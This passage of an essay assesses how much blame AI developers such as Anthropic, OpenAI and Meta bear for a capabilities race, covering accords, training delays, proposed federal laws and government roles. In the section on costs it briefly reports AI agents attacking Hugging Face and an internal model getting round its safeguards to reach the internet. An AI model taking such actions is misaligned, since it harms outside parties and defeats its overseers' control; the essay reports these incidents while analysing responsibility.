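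Meta signed the accord, although it had resisted a slowdown two weeks earlier. None of the reported controls limits how fast a company may develop AI, so Meta could sign without changing its position. Amodei called the accord only "a start". Anyone judging the signatories should treat their signatures as promises to be careful internally, not as evidence that any of them tried to end the race.

### Costs that the companies accepted

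OpenAI was the first to stop work. Heath (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that the company had paused its most advanced training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and had moved resources to safety. It delayed training again in September after another internal model got round its safeguards and reached the internet, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. These pauses set OpenAI back, but both followed its own failures. It should have paused after those failures anyway, so the pauses show little about whether it would slow down for the sake of a wider agreement.

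Anthropic's decision to delay its next model from November to January is better evidence, because Amodei says that no incident prompted it. If Anthropic's nearest rival is three months behind, the six-week delay gives up half of its lead. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff, including several of its most senior people, from making models more capable to making them safer. But investors didn't seem to regard the delay as ruinous. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16% on the day of the announcement, perhaps partly for other reasons.

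Anthropic now also waits 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future models. This is a small step, because its researchers can use older models during those two weeks, and if the company trained such a model every three months, the newest one would be unavailable for that research only about 15% of the time.

Meanwhile, the companies kept releasing more capable models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and the research group Epoch AI gave it 174 points on an index that combines many tests. That was 5 points above the previous best, or about four months of progress at the average pace since September 2024. Eight days later, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Constantin notes that on 29 November Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Amodei had written in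 an essay that he most wants to slow down self-improvement, and Hassabis had called the essay's direction correct.

None of this strictly breaks a promise. Both Amodei and Altman had said that pacing doesn't mean stopping, and the companies had probably done much of the work on these models before September. But Altman said that progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be", and nobody can observe how fast it would otherwise have been, so OpenAI could claim to have kept its word at almost any speed. A judge should give little credit for a promise like that until the company attaches a date or measurable limit to it.

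In November, Altman proposed a standard that is easier to check. He told the UN Security Council that developers should put off training a model unless they can make an "extremely strong" case that people will stay in control, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control*. Outsiders could hold OpenAI to this standard if it published each case before training began. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, also said there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

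### Binding rules and self-interest

Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, proposed a federal law, and Stanton (2026) summarises its principles in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and would have to admit evaluators. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block their release and even their training. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and would moderate the pace of the whole industry.

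Critics doubt Anthropic's motives. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to commercial ambition, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He argues that the September proposals all benefited Anthropic, partly because they would force rivals to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already had. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he didn't think the company's June warning was "a genuine call to slow down", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

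A rule can be good even if its sponsor profits from it. A law requiring smoke alarms saves lives even though it also enriches the companies that make them. So Karpf's argument matters more for judging how much credit Anthropic deserves than for deciding whether Congress should accept its ideas. Some of those ideas do favor the leading developer, because if everyone has to slow down by the same amount, whoever is ahead stays ahead. Giving officials the power to stop Anthropic's next training run is harder to explain as self-interest.

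Karpf also accused Amodei in September of wanting the public to trust the industry to regulate itself, which no longer fits what Amodei says. In November, Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, because one company that doesn't go along is enough to endanger the public.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for binding federal rules. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposed any federal law that would override state safety laws with rules weaker than the company's own proposals. Shortly before Amodei's first essay, OpenAI said it supported mandatory national requirements and standards for when development should slow or stop. But it is easy to support a law that hasn't been written, so anyone judging the companies will learn more from what their lobbyists say about specific clauses that would cost them money.

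Developers now have specific proposals to respond to. In early December, Transformer described three major proposals in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models, though none is law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any release of an advanced model, and the draft SAFE AI Act would allow officials to limit how fast capabilities grow. A developer that says it wants a speed limit should be able to say whether it supports the one in the SAFE AI Act and, if not, what it would change.

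Even a bill that passes may come too late. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, but Amodei warned in September that agents able to take over much of the internet could be 6 to 12 months away. A developer that shares his fear can't treat lobbying as a substitute for its own restraint.

### Whether governments take some of the blame

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs whom Stanton interviewed, expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation. Trump has described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", and in November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. Developers may therefore say that the government wanted them to hurry.

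A government can reduce a developer's blame by taking away its options, but not simply by approving of what it does. If officials ordered a company to build a dangerous system and threatened to seize the company if it refused, it could seriously claim that it was compelled. Nothing reported so far comes close to that. Trump's encouragement is more like that of a passenger who urges a driver to go faster. The passenger is to blame for urging, but the driver is no less to blame for speeding, so the total blame is greater.

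A government that declines to regulate similarly leaves a developer free to race without making it race. But this is a serious failure by the government, because it can stop developers from cutting safety in response to one another, which no developer can do. In Race 3, a law that did this would reduce the total risk from 30% to about 14%. That is a slightly larger reduction than if one developer left the race, and nobody would have to leave. A government that understood this and did nothing would bear a good deal of blame of its own.

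Developers are less to blame when the state has made cooperation harder. If the government enforces antitrust law against safety agreements and refuses any waiver, a developer that asked for one is less to blame for the lack of an agreement. But a developer can't use the lack of a waiver as an excuse if it never asked for one, or the lack of helpful rules if it lobbied against them.

A competing state is best treated as another developer. China's part in the race doesn't change what an American company did or knew, but it limits how much good a slowdown in democracies could do. Amodei accepts this limit, and says Chinese projects will overtake American companies if they slow down by more than their lead, which he puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If American developers all worked at half speed for a year, they would lose six months of progress, which would use up a six-month lead.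 So competition with China is a fair reason to refuse a pause of several years that China doesn't join, but a poor reason to refuse a delay of a few weeks. Controls on chip exports, which Amodei also supports, might allow a longer delay.

States can also negotiate with each other, which companies can't do for them. Amodei praised the White House for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would be much less than a joint limit on the speed of AI development, but it would help each side learn about accidents that might persuade it to accept one.

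Companies also influence what governments want. After the 2025 Paris AI summit, Anthropic said that democracies must lead in AI, and it listed this before its other concerns. There are good reasons to fear an authoritarian lead, but a developer that helped persuade officials they were in a race can't put all the blame for that belief on the officials.

### Knowledge, position and power

Developers' own warnings are good evidence of what they knew. Basu reports that Anthropic told prospective investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A Council on Foreign Relations article argued that the company's June warning still understated the dangers of self-improving AI and the difficulty of controlling it.

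Anthropic's honest warnings about the danger are evidence against it, but they also count against any rival that could have read them. Suppose two doctors read the same worrying study of a drug and both go on prescribing it, but only one tells patients about the study. Both knew of the danger, and the one who kept quiet behaved worse. Zuckerberg is more optimistic about AI than Amodei, and an honest, well-founded belief that the danger is small would reduce Meta's blame. But Meta's own chief scientist signed the July statement, so its leaders had good reason to examine the worry before dismissing it.

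A developer's position in the race affects what it could have done. A leader loses less by slowing down first because it has time to spare, and its slowing has more effect because rivals watch it closely. A company a year behind would change little by pausing. But followers become powerful once the leaders propose an agreement. If one uncontrolled developer is enough to create the danger, as in Race 2, the agreement needs everyone to join, so any one company can block it by refusing. A follower that refuses may therefore deserve a lot of blame for blocking an attempt to end the race, even if it deserves little for the race's speed.

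Developers' leaders also differ in how freely they can change course. Zuckerberg has long controlled a majority of the votes at Meta, so he could hardly say that shareholders forced him to race. Altman put off OpenAI's stock-market listing because he thought the company could do its safety work better in private, though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. Anthropic went ahead with its listing in November. As a public benefit corporation, it has directors who must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits, which gives them more legal room than most to accept a loss for safety. If they later say that investors won't let them stop, the company will have taken on that pressure after warning those same investors about extinction.
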